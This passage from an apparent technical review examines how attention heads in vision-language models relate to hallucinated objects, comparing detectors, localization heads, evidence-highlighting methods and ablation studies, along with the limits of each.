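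Wang, Jin and colleagues tested the detector by adding its steps one at a time. On COCO captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the role left the AUROC unchanged at 92.62%, although the method's name suggests that the role matters. Averaging the shares over the heads in each layer, instead of keeping the heads separate, lowered the AUROC to 82.65%. This is probably because some heads attend more to the image when the model hallucinates and others attend less, so averaging cancels much of the difference. Image attention also had the opposite association with hallucination in yes/no questions from the one it had in captions.

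To check whether the pattern was only an effect of position, they paired each hallucinated word with the nearest available correct word in the same caption. The differences in attention were consistent between two random halves of the captions. The 10% of heads with the largest differences in one half accounted for 21% to 33% of the total squared difference in the other, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. Removing the usual trend with position changed the results little. This is good evidence that a pattern exists apart from position, but the detector's main scores come from unmatched words. One of its four inputs per head is attention to the model's own output, which grows with position, so position may still account for part of the 92.93% score.

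Yes/no questions avoid the problem, since the answer is always the first word. On POPE, Wang, Jin and colleagues supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the model's answer to each question and tested whether the detector could identify the wrong one. It had an AUROC of 96.98% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The probability the model gave to each answer already achieved 93.30%, so attention added fewer than four points. They acknowledge that the attention pattern could cause hallucination, result from it or reflect a partial attempt at correction.

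More detailed attention data did not guarantee a better detector. The same comparison included DHCP (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which feeds a large network the attention from every head to every image token, about 590,000 numbers per word. Its AUROC on COCO captions was 93.34% for InstructBLIP, 81.95% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 65.00% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The comparison does not hold position fixed for DHCP either.

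One early result seems to contradict the importance of position. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) combined the image attention of 32 heads with position, number of mentions and several measures of confidence, and reached an AUROC of about 91% on LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO images. They then ranked eleven kinds of input by how early a selection procedure picked them. Number of mentions came first, attention second and position last.

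But the procedure ranks each input by how much it adds to those already chosen, and position may add little because other inputs already carry the same information. The third-ranked input, for example, was the sum of the log probabilities of all words up to the object. Each word adds another negative number, so the sum roughly tracks how many words came before the object. Position could therefore have a large effect despite the low rank Fieback and colleagues found for it.

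The next table compares the detectors on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for COCO images. The scores come from different samples of images, so a gap of a few points between studies is not evidence that one detector is better.

| Detector | Attention it uses | AUROC | Control for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | To the image, averaged over heads | 74% to 81.5% | None |
| PAS | To the model's own text, averaged over heads | 84.2% | None |
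| Network by Jiang and colleagues | To the image, for 448 separate heads | 90.2% | None |
| DHCP | To each image token, for every head | 82.0% | None in this comparison |
| Role-Break | To four parts of the input, for every head | 92.9% | For the pattern, not for this score |
| HaloProbe | To the 20 most attended patches, for every head | 93.5% | Yes, in training; 87.7% for its second network on position-balanced words |

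Average attention, whether to the image or to the model's own text, seems to be mostly a proxy for a word's position and repetition. It detects hallucinated words about as well as those two factors alone, and the difference in image attention between real and hallucinated words largely disappears once we control for them. The pattern of attention across individual heads provides additional information, but it isn't simply lower attention to the image, and a detector has to learn from labelled examples which heads matter in a given model.

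### What the attended patches contain

All these detectors measure how much attention each patch receives, not what the patch contains. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, argue that this content separates real objects from hallucinated ones. They examined LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 500 COCO images and concentrated on layers 20 to 27, where they found that object words attend to the image most. In those layers, words for real and hallucinated objects attended to the image about equally.

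That comparison pooled words from all positions, which could hide a difference in either direction. But Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position and found that attention to the image in the late layers was no lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones. Together, the two results make it unlikely that hallucinated words generally lack attention to the image in these layers.

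Wang, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to find out how the model had interpreted the patches it attended to. This technique uses the model's last step to convert a hidden state from inside the model into word probabilities. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the patches it attended to yielded fragments such as "suit" and "lug", the start of "luggage". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground, and the lens did not yield "phone" there. The choice of layers matters because, as Jiang and colleagues found, image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B begin to yield sensible words only at about layer 19.

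Wang, Yang and colleagues turned this observation into a detector. It takes the three image tokens that receive the most attention and flags the object as hallucinated unless the lens yields a word similar in meaning to the object's name. Its precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.80, for an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR. An older method that searches the whole image for the object's name with the logit lens also had an F1 of 0.68, so knowing where the model attended seems to help. They do not report an AUROC, so the detector can't be compared directly with HaloProbe or Role-Break.

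One flag in five is wrong, so the rule has exceptions, and *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one. A model's description of a fruit stand included apples and oranges that were not there. Three image tokens in an area of papayas had received much of the attention, and the logit lens decoded those same tokens as "apple" and "orange". When Che and colleagues replaced the three tokens with zeros, both fruits disappeared from the description and the kiwis actually in the picture appeared. A check for agreement between patch and word would have accepted this hallucination, because the model had misidentified the fruit before the word attended to it.

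Wang, Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale. They masked the patches that a hallucinated word had attended to most and had the model describe the image again. In some cases the word disappeared. The masked area in these cases was often ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking shape that the model had called a bowl, and they attribute these errors to visual uncertainty. In other cases the word came back and attention moved to another part of the image. A typical example is an invented microwave in a kitchen, and they attribute these errors to the language prior. Errors of the first kind were about twice as common in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

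If that ratio is right, most hallucinated objects in this model start from something in the picture, and making the model attend more to the same patches could reinforce the error. In the microwave cases, by contrast, the logit lens often yielded the name of an object that was in the attended area, but the model followed the context and wrote "microwave" anyway.

The ratio depends on how often a word would be missing from a new description anyway. Che and colleagues partly checked this by treating real objects in the same way. On 200 COCO images chosen because they reliably cause hallucinations, zeroing the eight most attended image tokens removed about 80% of hallucinated objects but only about 10% of real ones, perhaps because real objects usually cover many more than eight patches.

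Even here, an object's position in the description may account for part of the difference. Any change to the image can alter an early word, and every altered word changes what the model writes next, so the end of a description is less stable than the beginning. Hallucinated objects are concentrated near the end and usually appear only once, so they are more likely to disappear whichever patches the experimenter masks. Masking the same number of random patches and comparing objects at the same position would show how large this effect is.

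## Heads that look at the right place, even when the answer is wrong

A head's image attention shows how much it attends to the image, but not where. A map over the image can show where, but averaging the maps of all heads produces mostly noise. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that a few heads, which they call localization heads, are far more precise than the average. When the prompt describes an object, these heads attend to the part of the image that contains it.

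### How to find a localization head

Kang and colleagues took 1,000 random examples from RefCOCO, a collection of COCO photographs with short phrases that each describe one object. They gave a model each image and its phrase, and recorded each head's attention at the last text token, which can carry information about the whole phrase because it comes after it. They left out the first two layers, which are known to work differently from the rest.

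They first measured each head's attention to the image. Most heads scored low, and they kept only those above a threshold as candidates. They set the threshold at the score where the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply, which was 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

They then measured whether the attention formed a compact cluster. In each map they marked the patches with above-average weight and grouped marked patches that touched, including diagonally. From the sizes of these clusters they computed the spatial entropy:

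$$H=-\sum_{i}P(C_i)\log P(C_i),\qquad P(C_i)=\frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|}$$

Here |C_i| is the number of patches in cluster i. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if 40 marked patches form a single cluster and about 1.39 if they form four clusters of 10.

For each example, Kang and colleagues listed the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy. They then ranked heads by how often they appeared on these lists. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, heads 24 and 13 of layer 14 appeared most often.

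This procedure doesn't use the object's true location, so a head that always attended to the same corner of the image could also rank highly. Kang and colleagues therefore compared the maps with the labelled outlines of the objects. The maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the right object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

Both measurements were necessary. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, heads chosen by image attention alone located 23.9% of objects correctly, heads chosen by entropy alone located 31.3%, and heads chosen by both located 87.2%. Choosing the best-scoring heads separately for each image lowered accuracy to 67.4%, probably because a compact cluster in a single map can fall anywhere in the image. Heads that form such clusters consistently across images are more likely to be attending to what the text refers to.

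### From attention maps to boxes

Turning the maps into a box requires no further training. Kang and colleagues smooth the maps of the top three heads, add them and keep the patches with above-average values. The predicted box is the smallest rectangle around the largest connected area of these patches. It counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

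| Method | Fine-tuned to locate objects | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | No | 86.5% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | No | 87.2% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| GroundVLP | No | 65.0% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Shikra-7B | Yes | 87.0% | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| Ferret-7B | Yes | 87.5% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| CogVLM-17B | Yes | 92.8% | 88.7% | 89.8% |

The percentages are for the validation sets of RefCOCO and two related collections. Three heads of an ordinary LLaVA model are about as accurate as Shikra and Ferret, vision-language models of the same size fine-tuned for this task. The larger CogVLM is clearly more accurate.

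Kang and colleagues pass the box to SAM, a separate segmentation model, to get an exact outline. The outlines from three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.2 on a measure of overlap with the true ones, compared with 74.1 for LISA-7B, a model fine-tuned for segmentation. Some of this accuracy comes from SAM. One head scored 70.3 and five heads scored 65.4, so adding heads eventually makes the map worse.

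These models may still have learned about location in their original training, which Kang and colleagues note may have included box coordinates. But when the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the coordinates itself, it was right only 2.92% of the time on RefCOCOg, compared with 82.3% when they used its attention maps. Although expressing a location in numbers is a separate skill, the gap shows that a model can have accurate information in a few heads and still answer incorrectly.

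RefCOCO phrases describe objects that are in the image, so these results don't show where localization heads attend when a model names an absent object. Kang and colleagues describe one failure in which the attention map matches the error. LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked for the banana "third from right" and picked the wrong one, and a localization head had attended to both the third and the fourth. If most errors were like this, a wrong answer would usually mean the model had attended to the wrong place.

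### Attention to the evidence when the answer is wrong

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Seeing but Not Believing* using VisualCOT, a dataset of questions about images in which people have marked the region that contains the evidence for the answer, such as a line of text in a document. They averaged attention over all heads in each layer and compared the attention to image tokens inside the marked region with the attention to those outside it, separately for right and wrong answers.

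In the deeper layers of models from several families, tokens in the marked region received much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, a model attended to the right region but linked "Logitech" to "nano receiver", a connection the image did not support. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the language prior, since the two terms often appear together in text.

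They call this pattern "seeing but not believing", but a model can attend to a region without seeing what is in it. Many VisualCOT questions involve reading small print, and the image encoder may not have captured the letters well enough. The model could then attend to the right line and still misread it. The comparison also averages over many wrong answers, so it can hide a minority in which the model attended elsewhere.

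Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy they call visual evidence augmentation (VEA). They first used 100 labelled examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best separated evidence patches from other patches. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19, with an average AUROC of 92.13%. Layer 14 also contains the two best localization heads that Kang and colleagues found in this model.

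For each new question, VEA averages the attention maps of the chosen layers, removes isolated bright spots and smooths the result. It then darkens the image wherever attention was low:

$$\text{new pixel}=\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e\big)\times\text{old pixel}$$

Here e is the smoothed attention at that pixel. The experiments set α to 0.5, so a pixel with e = 1 keeps its full brightness and one with e = 0 loses half. The model then answers the question from the altered image.

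Across eight models and four datasets of questions about text in images, VEA raised exact-match accuracy by an average of 5.67 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 73.4% to 78.4%, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 38.5% to 49.6%. Simply telling the models to focus on the relevant evidence changed accuracy by less than a point.

Half of these results did not come from the model's own attention. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used too much memory, so Liu, Chen and colleagues gave them images highlighted using attention from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gains in those models show that highlighting helps, but not that the models had located the evidence themselves. The four Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models used their own attention and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

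With VEA, the prompt also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region, which could by itself raise the number of exact matches. The plain instruction to focus on the evidence lacked this restriction, so it is not a full control. Some exact-match scores are also higher than the corresponding word-overlap scores, which is impossible under strict matching, so the scoring was probably more lenient than exact matching.

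### Attention after a false statement

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, induced errors by inserting a false sentence, such as "The walls of the bathroom are blue", at the start of a model's reasoning. The model then continued with the image still in its input. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one, so the model could evidently get the information it needed from the image.

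On photographs, ten models recovered and gave the right answer in 49.8% of cases on average, and adopted the false claim in 46.0%. With a neutral sentence in the same place, they gave the right answer in 94.3% of cases. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the image with a written description, the models recovered in about 86% of cases. The models could therefore reject a false sentence, but they did so much less often when the evidence was an image.

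Lyu and colleagues tested whether the models had stopped attending to the image by measuring image attention in four middle layers over the first 100 tokens after the false sentence. They tested four models on photographs, charts and pages of mathematics, which gave 12 combinations. In all of them, responses that adopted the false claim had at least 74% as much image attention as those that recovered. Nine combinations showed no clear difference, and in the other three the responses that recovered had 30% to 36% more. Both groups were measured over the same stretch of text, so position is unlikely to distort this comparison much, unlike one between early and late words in a caption.

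They also checked where the attention fell in 159 photographs with labelled objects. When MiMo-VL-7B adopted the false claim, attention was 3.9 times as dense on the object in question as on the rest of the image, about the same as when it recovered (3.8 times). InternVL3.5-8B also favoured the object when it adopted the claim, but only half as strongly as when it recovered (1.5 times against 3.1). Where this model attends therefore seems related to its answer, although it may attend more to the object because it has already begun to reject the claim.

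The clearest difference was in the written reasoning. Among responses that ended with the false answer, one AI annotator found that only 2.4% noted any conflict with the image, and another found 7.3%. Doubling the attention scores of image tokens in the middle layers lowered recovery by 2.7 points in InternVL3.5-8B and raised it by 0.5 points in MiMo-VL-7B. Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning that corrects a false sentence raised recovery from 61.1% to 88.4% in InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% in MiMo-VL-7B. Fine-tuning on the same questions with true sentences helped much less in InternVL3.5-8B and made MiMo-VL-7B worse.

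This suggests that the models mostly failed to check the claim, rather than failing to attend to the image. But the researchers wrote the false sentences, and models may invent objects on their own for other reasons.

### A contrary result from visual puzzles

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested models on a benchmark of multiple-choice puzzles based on human intelligence tests, such as mentally rotating a shape or folding paper. For 200 puzzles, they measured how much of the attention on the image went to each answer option while a model reasoned. They did not find that models favour the right place when their answer is wrong.

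| Answer | Attention to the correct option | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (87 puzzles) | 0.24 | 0.16 for the other options, on average | < 0.001 |
| Wrong (113 puzzles) | 0.17 | 0.18 for the option the model chose | 0.40 |

When the answer was wrong, attention to the chosen option and to the correct one did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). The difference was still not significant after adjusting for patches that attract attention regardless of the question (p = 0.31). The reported statistics imply that any difference was probably smaller than the 0.08 in correctly solved puzzles, though they don't prove that there was none.

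Sinha and colleagues conclude that models can locate the relevant information but fail to reason over it. Their result for wrong answers fits this conclusion poorly, since the correct option received no more attention than the wrong one. They also report a positive correlation between attention to the correct option and accuracy, which is puzzling because accuracy was only 35.7% in the quarter of puzzles with the most such attention, below the 43.5% for the whole sample.

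The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement with Liu, Chen and colleagues. A question about a receipt has its evidence in one place, whereas a puzzle requires the model to compare all the options. If the model attends equally to two options, it may have compared them properly and then drawn the wrong conclusion.

The choice of layer probably matters too. Sinha and colleagues used only the last layer, but the best layers for locating evidence are usually earlier. One method that Liu, Chen and colleagues compared with VEA also relies on the last layer. In Gemma 3 4B, its AUROC for finding the evidence was 51.2%, barely better than chance, compared with 80.0% for VEA. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 75.2% and 85.2%. The last-layer method reduces its map to a yes/no mask, which may explain some of the gap.

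Both results average over heads, so averaging alone can't explain why they disagree, but it does make them harder to interpret. Suppose the evidence covers 5% of an image, and two of a layer's 32 heads each put 60% of their image attention on it while the other 30 spread theirs evenly. If all heads attend to the image equally strongly, the evidence receives 8.4% of the layer's image attention, or 1.7 times its share of the area. If one of the two precise heads misses the evidence and spreads its attention evenly instead, the evidence still receives 1.3 times its share. Judging by the average, the model would seem to have found the right place, although half of its precise heads had missed it. A better test would compare the attention maps of individual localization heads for right and wrong answers to the same kind of question.

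### What an attention map leaves out

Even a perfect attention map of a single head would not show whether the model used the content of the patches the head attended to, because the map leaves out the value vectors that the head adds up. If a patch's value vector is short, the head copies little from it, even when its attention weight is large. If the vector contains the patch's texture but not its colour, the head can attend to a blue wall without passing on that it is blue. Later layers may also leave the copied information unused or override it.

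Lyu and colleagues found some signs of this in the models' hidden states. They trained a simple classifier to predict the true answer, such as the real colour of the object, from the hidden state at the end of the false sentence. In InternVL3.5-8B it was right in about 34% of cases, not much better than the 28.8% achievable from the false answer alone. In MiMo-VL-7B it reached about 40%. Little of the true answer was readable from that hidden state, though the models could still retrieve it from the image later in their reasoning.

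They then used the logit lens to compare how strongly the hidden states after the false sentence favoured the true answer over the false one. In this comparison, MiMo-VL-7B's responses that recovered differed from those that adopted the claim only in layers 32 to 36, well after the middle layers where the researchers had measured image attention. An attention map cannot show what happens between those layers, or whether the answer would have been different without a particular head. To test a head's effect on the answer, researchers have to change its output and see what the model writes.

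## Finding the heads behind hallucinated words by removing them

The simplest way to change a head's output is to remove it, which researchers call ablation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares ablation to knocking out a gene to find out what it does.

In zero ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, so the head adds nothing to its layer's sum. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces it with the head's average output, taken over many inputs or over all positions in one prompt. The head then contributes a typical amount but no longer carries information about the particular word or image. If one number in a head's output usually lies between 3 and 5, for example, zero is well outside that range, while the mean is inside it.

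Removing a single head often changes very little. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) examined a translation model and found that only 8 of the 96 encoder heads significantly changed translation quality when removed individually. For four of those eight, removal improved the translations. Some heads can therefore make a model's output worse, and the search for heads behind hallucination depends on this.

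### Scoring a head by the words it supports

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*, applied zero ablation to LLaVA-1.5-7B. They had the model describe 1,500 COCO images and used the COCO labels to sort the objects it named into hallucinated and correct ones. They then ran the model over the same descriptions with one component switched off, and recorded how the probability of each hallucinated word changed. A component's influence is the average drop:

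$$I_c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{hallucinated}}\Big[P_M(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})-P_{M\setminus c}(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here M is the full model, M∖c is the model without component c, and m is the number of hallucinated words. The probability of each word y_t depends on the image v, the prompt x and the preceding text y_{<t}. The preceding text is the same in both runs, so each difference compares two probabilities for the same word at the same position.

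Yang and colleagues first removed either the whole attention part or the whole feed-forward network from a layer. On average, removing the attention part lowered the probability of hallucinated words about 3.5 times as much, although it has half as many parameters. This fits the idea that the errors depend on information that heads move between positions. But correct words may depend on attention just as much, so the ratio doesn't show that attention is especially responsible for errors.

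For single heads, they dealt with this problem by subtracting the head's influence on correct object words. They call the result the contrastive influence score:

$$I_{h,\text{contrastive}}=I_{h,\text{hallucinated}}-I_{h,\text{correct}}$$

Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of a hallucinated "oven" from 0.40 to 0.25 and that of a correct "refrigerator" from 0.60 to 0.58. The head's score is the first drop minus the second, or 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. Removing another head, which the model uses to name objects of any kind, might also lower "oven" to 0.25 but lower "refrigerator" to 0.44, for a score of −0.01. If the score counted only the drop for "oven", the two heads would score the same.

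The subtraction also made the intervention more effective. When Yang and colleagues suppressed attention to text in the 20 highest-scoring heads, CHAIRs fell from 51.8 to 29.6, compared with 41.8 when they chose the 20 heads by influence on hallucinated words alone.

Real scores are much smaller than 0.13. Even the most prominent heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B score around 0.01, so removing one of them changes the gap between hallucinated and correct words by about one percentage point. The ranking of heads is fairly stable, however. The rank correlation was 0.93 between scores from 500 images and scores from 1,000, and 0.96 between scores from mean ablation and scores from zero ablation.

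Word position could still affect the contrast, because hallucinated words tend to come later in a caption than correct ones. A head that attends to the model's own text has more text to attend to by then, so removing it may affect late words more, whether they are right or wrong. Some of the highest-scoring heads may therefore just be the ones that matter most for late words.

The model's confidence could distort the scores too. If removing a head lowers a word's logit by one, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.27, but one of 0.95 falls only to 0.87. If the model is less sure of hallucinated objects, a head that supports all objects equally will get a positive contrastive score. Yang and colleagues obtained a similar ranking with log probabilities (a rank correlation of 0.89), but this doesn't rule out the distortion, because the log probability also falls more for the less certain word (by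 0.62 in this example, compared with 0.08). Comparing words with similar positions and probabilities would be a better check.

### What the highest-scoring heads have in common

Yang and colleagues call the 20 highest-scoring heads "hallucination heads" and the 20 lowest-scoring heads "non-hallucination heads". The second name is slightly misleading because the lowest scores are negative, meaning that removing those heads harms correct words more than hallucinated ones. The comparison is therefore between two extremes rather than between unusual and ordinary heads.

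Both groups lie mostly in the middle and deep layers. Hallucination heads put 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image, while in the other group, attention to text and attention to the image differ by a factor of only 1.35. These figures exclude the system prompt, which often attracts attention regardless of its meaning.

These heads' strong preference for text suggests that they continue the caption from its wording, as a language model would without an image. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave Vicuna, LLaVA's base language model, the same prompts and descriptions with a placeholder instead of the image. They compared the two models' attention maps over the description. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top non-hallucination head. In MiniGPT-4, it was 0.93 and 0.59, respectively.

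They also repeated LLaVA's visual instruction training and tracked how far each head's attention moved from its starting point. The three most prominent hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly than the three most prominent in the other group.

Hallucination heads probably inherited much of their behaviour from the language model, but it is less clear whether this has anything to do with hallucination. A head that attends mostly to text would probably resemble its counterpart in the original language model anyway, because the image barely affects its output. Head 4 in layer 31 also attends heavily to text but has no influence on hallucination, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may keep the writing fluent. They therefore treat the preference for text as a symptom of hallucination heads rather than a way to identify them. Sandhu and colleagues likewise used a drop in image attention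 only to shortlist heads, which they then screened by ablation.

Hallucination heads may be less common in larger models. Yang and colleagues counted the heads that scored more than a quarter of the highest score in the same model. They found 42 in the 7B version of LLaVA (4.1% of all heads), 37 in the 13B version (2.3%) and 10 in the 34B version (0.3%). But the threshold depends on the top score, so a single head with an unusually high score can lower the count. The 34B model also belongs to a later generation, so size isn't the only difference.

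Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, refined the score in March 2026. They start with the same difference between hallucinated and correct words, S_h, and divide it by a measure of how much the head's effect varies from word to word:

$$E_h=\frac{S_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_N^2}}$$

The two variances are those of the head's effects on hallucinated words and on correct words. Suppose two heads each have a difference of 0.01. If one head's standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.04, its effect size is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the other's are 0.3 and 0.4, its effect size is only 0.02. The effect size therefore favours heads with a consistent effect over heads whose average depends on a few extreme cases.

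Sun and colleagues compared three groups of twenty heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, including a group of average heads that the earlier comparison lacked.

| Heads | Attention to text divided by attention to the image | Similarity to Vicuna's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive to hallucination | 5.1 | 0.81 |
| Average | 2.4 | not reported |
| Least sensitive to hallucination | 1.5 | 0.69 |

Average heads also attend more to text than to the image, but the most sensitive heads do so more strongly. The results agree closely with those of Yang and colleagues, but both groups used nearly the same score on the same model, so the agreement is weak evidence about other models.

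Sun and colleagues also describe an imbalance between individual tokens, in which some receive far more attention than their contribution to predicting the next word justifies. Hallucinated words typically appear within 15 tokens after one of these. In their example, the token is a line break, followed by an invented car and other vehicles. This pattern would be evidence that such tokens cause hallucination only if correct words followed them less often. Line breaks also tend to come in the middle of LLaVA's descriptions, and later words are more often wrong anyway.

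Their correction acts on the 20 most sensitive heads. If one of these heads attends too much to text, the correction multiplies its weights on text by 0.1 and its weights on the image by 3.5. It also evens out the weights so that fewer tokens dominate. In LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIRs from 51.8 to 28.8 and CHAIRi from 13.7 to 8.6, while F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.86. If precision is one minus CHAIRi, object recall stayed at about 80%, so the improvement did not come from leaving out more of the objects in the image.

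Most of the gain came from reweighting text and image, which alone lowered CHAIRs to 32.1. Evening out the weights alone lowered it only to 48.6. The paper's headline reduction of 35.1% is relative to the second-best method on MiniGPT-4, and the reduction relative to the unmodified model was about 50%. The correction reduces attention to text and raises attention to the image at the same time, so these results don't show which change helped.

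### Heads that pass on a false statement from the prompt

It is hard to tell which earlier words misled the model in an ordinary caption. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by putting a false number in the prompt. The researchers took photographs in which a model had counted the objects correctly and asked it to describe more objects than the image showed, such as four waterlilies instead of three. They tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, all with about 7 billion parameters.

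When an image contained two to four objects, the models usually resisted the false number. With more than four, they accepted it in up to 80% to 90% of cases. In one example, models described fifty-nine cats in an image of nine.

The researchers mean-ablated one head at a time, replacing its output at every position with its average over the sequence. They ranked heads by how often ablating them changed the answer from the false number to the true one. They then removed the top three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

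| Model | False number, unmodified | False number, random heads removed | False number, top heads removed | True number, unmodified | True number, top heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

The models could still count without these heads. When the researchers asked only how many objects there were, removing the heads changed accuracy by about one point in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and raised it by more than four points in LLaVA-OneVision.

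The researchers selected and tested the heads on the same benchmark, which may exaggerate the effect. For a better test, they kept the same heads and asked the models to describe objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. Removing the heads reduced acceptance of the false colour from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro, so the heads evidently pass on more than numbers.

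These heads differ from the hallucination heads that Yang and colleagues found in ordinary captions. The most influential head in each of the three models is in the first layer, as are seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision. The heads also don't share a preference for text. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attends mostly to nearby text, the one in Janus-Pro attends almost entirely to the image, and the one in Qwen2-VL attends to both.

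Removing these heads barely changed accuracy on POPE, where the questions contain no false statement. Accuracy stayed at 89.3% in LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point in the other two models. So the heads that make a model accept a false statement are probably not the main cause of its errors on ordinary yes/no questions about objects.

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have the same base language model and share five of their top ten heads, which again suggests that such behaviour comes from the language model. But removing heads in the first layer alters the input to every later layer. In LLaVA-OneVision, the removal raised the share of attention on the image by 12 percentage points in the layer that changed most. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the remaining heads attending more to the image.

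### Why the effect of removing a head is hard to interpret

The replacement value can itself cause damage. Later layers never received zeros from that head during training and may respond to them unpredictably. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deleting information from "spoofing", in which the replacement gives the rest of the model misleading information.

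To separate the two, they searched for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. This constant carries no more information about the input than zeros do, so any extra harm from zeros must come from spoofing. They tested the text-only model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zeros and 33.0% as much as the mean.

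If LLaVA responds in a similar way, zero ablation greatly overstates how much its heads matter. This is less of a problem for the ranking by Yang and colleagues, which stayed nearly the same with mean ablation. But their finding that attention has 3.5 times the influence of the feed-forward networks depends more on the choice to replace outputs with zeros, because it compares the sizes of effects.

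Ablation can also make a head look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. Changes elsewhere in the model made up for the other 0.3. In their experiments, the amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

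Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of this effect to normalisation, which rescales the model's hidden state according to its size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the rescaling magnifies everything that remains. This can raise a word's probability even if no other head compensates for the missing one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the rest comes from components that already counteract the removed one in the intact model, and do so less when there is less to counteract. Removing a component completely can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on, so they changed the component's signal in steps. In four text-only models judging whether statements were true, the response was nearly a straight line for 68 of 81 later components, of which 52 were counterweights. A backup that switched on only after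 a certain loss of signal would have produced a bend in the line.

The same difficulty arises in vision-language models. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the main object in an image and stopped one head at a time from passing on image information. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's score. A head with a contrastive influence score near zero may therefore still contribute to hallucination if other heads can compensate for its removal.

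Heads also tend to have more than one function. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform at least two tasks. The contrastive influence score subtracts a head's effect on correct object words, but not its effect on colours, grammar or reading text in an image. A head with a high score could therefore still be essential for one of these.

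The effect of removing several heads together can't be predicted by adding up their individual effects. In LLaVA-OneVision, removing each of the three heads that most often passed on a false number corrected 49.0%, 37.9% and 30.2% of the errors. These figures sum to more than 100%, but removing all three heads together corrected 72.4%. In Qwen2-VL, removing the top three heads together corrected 67.1% of errors, but removing the top ten corrected only 3.4%, even though removing any one of the ten alone had helped. The researchers suggest that removing so many heads interfered with the model's ability to generate text.

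Removing several heads together can also have a larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small model in which removing any single head lowered accuracy by 1% at most. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, and the others could together replace it. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) tested five vision-language models on conflicting text and images. Removing the heads that promoted hallucinated answers reduced hallucination, but also removing the heads that resisted such answers often cancelled the gain.

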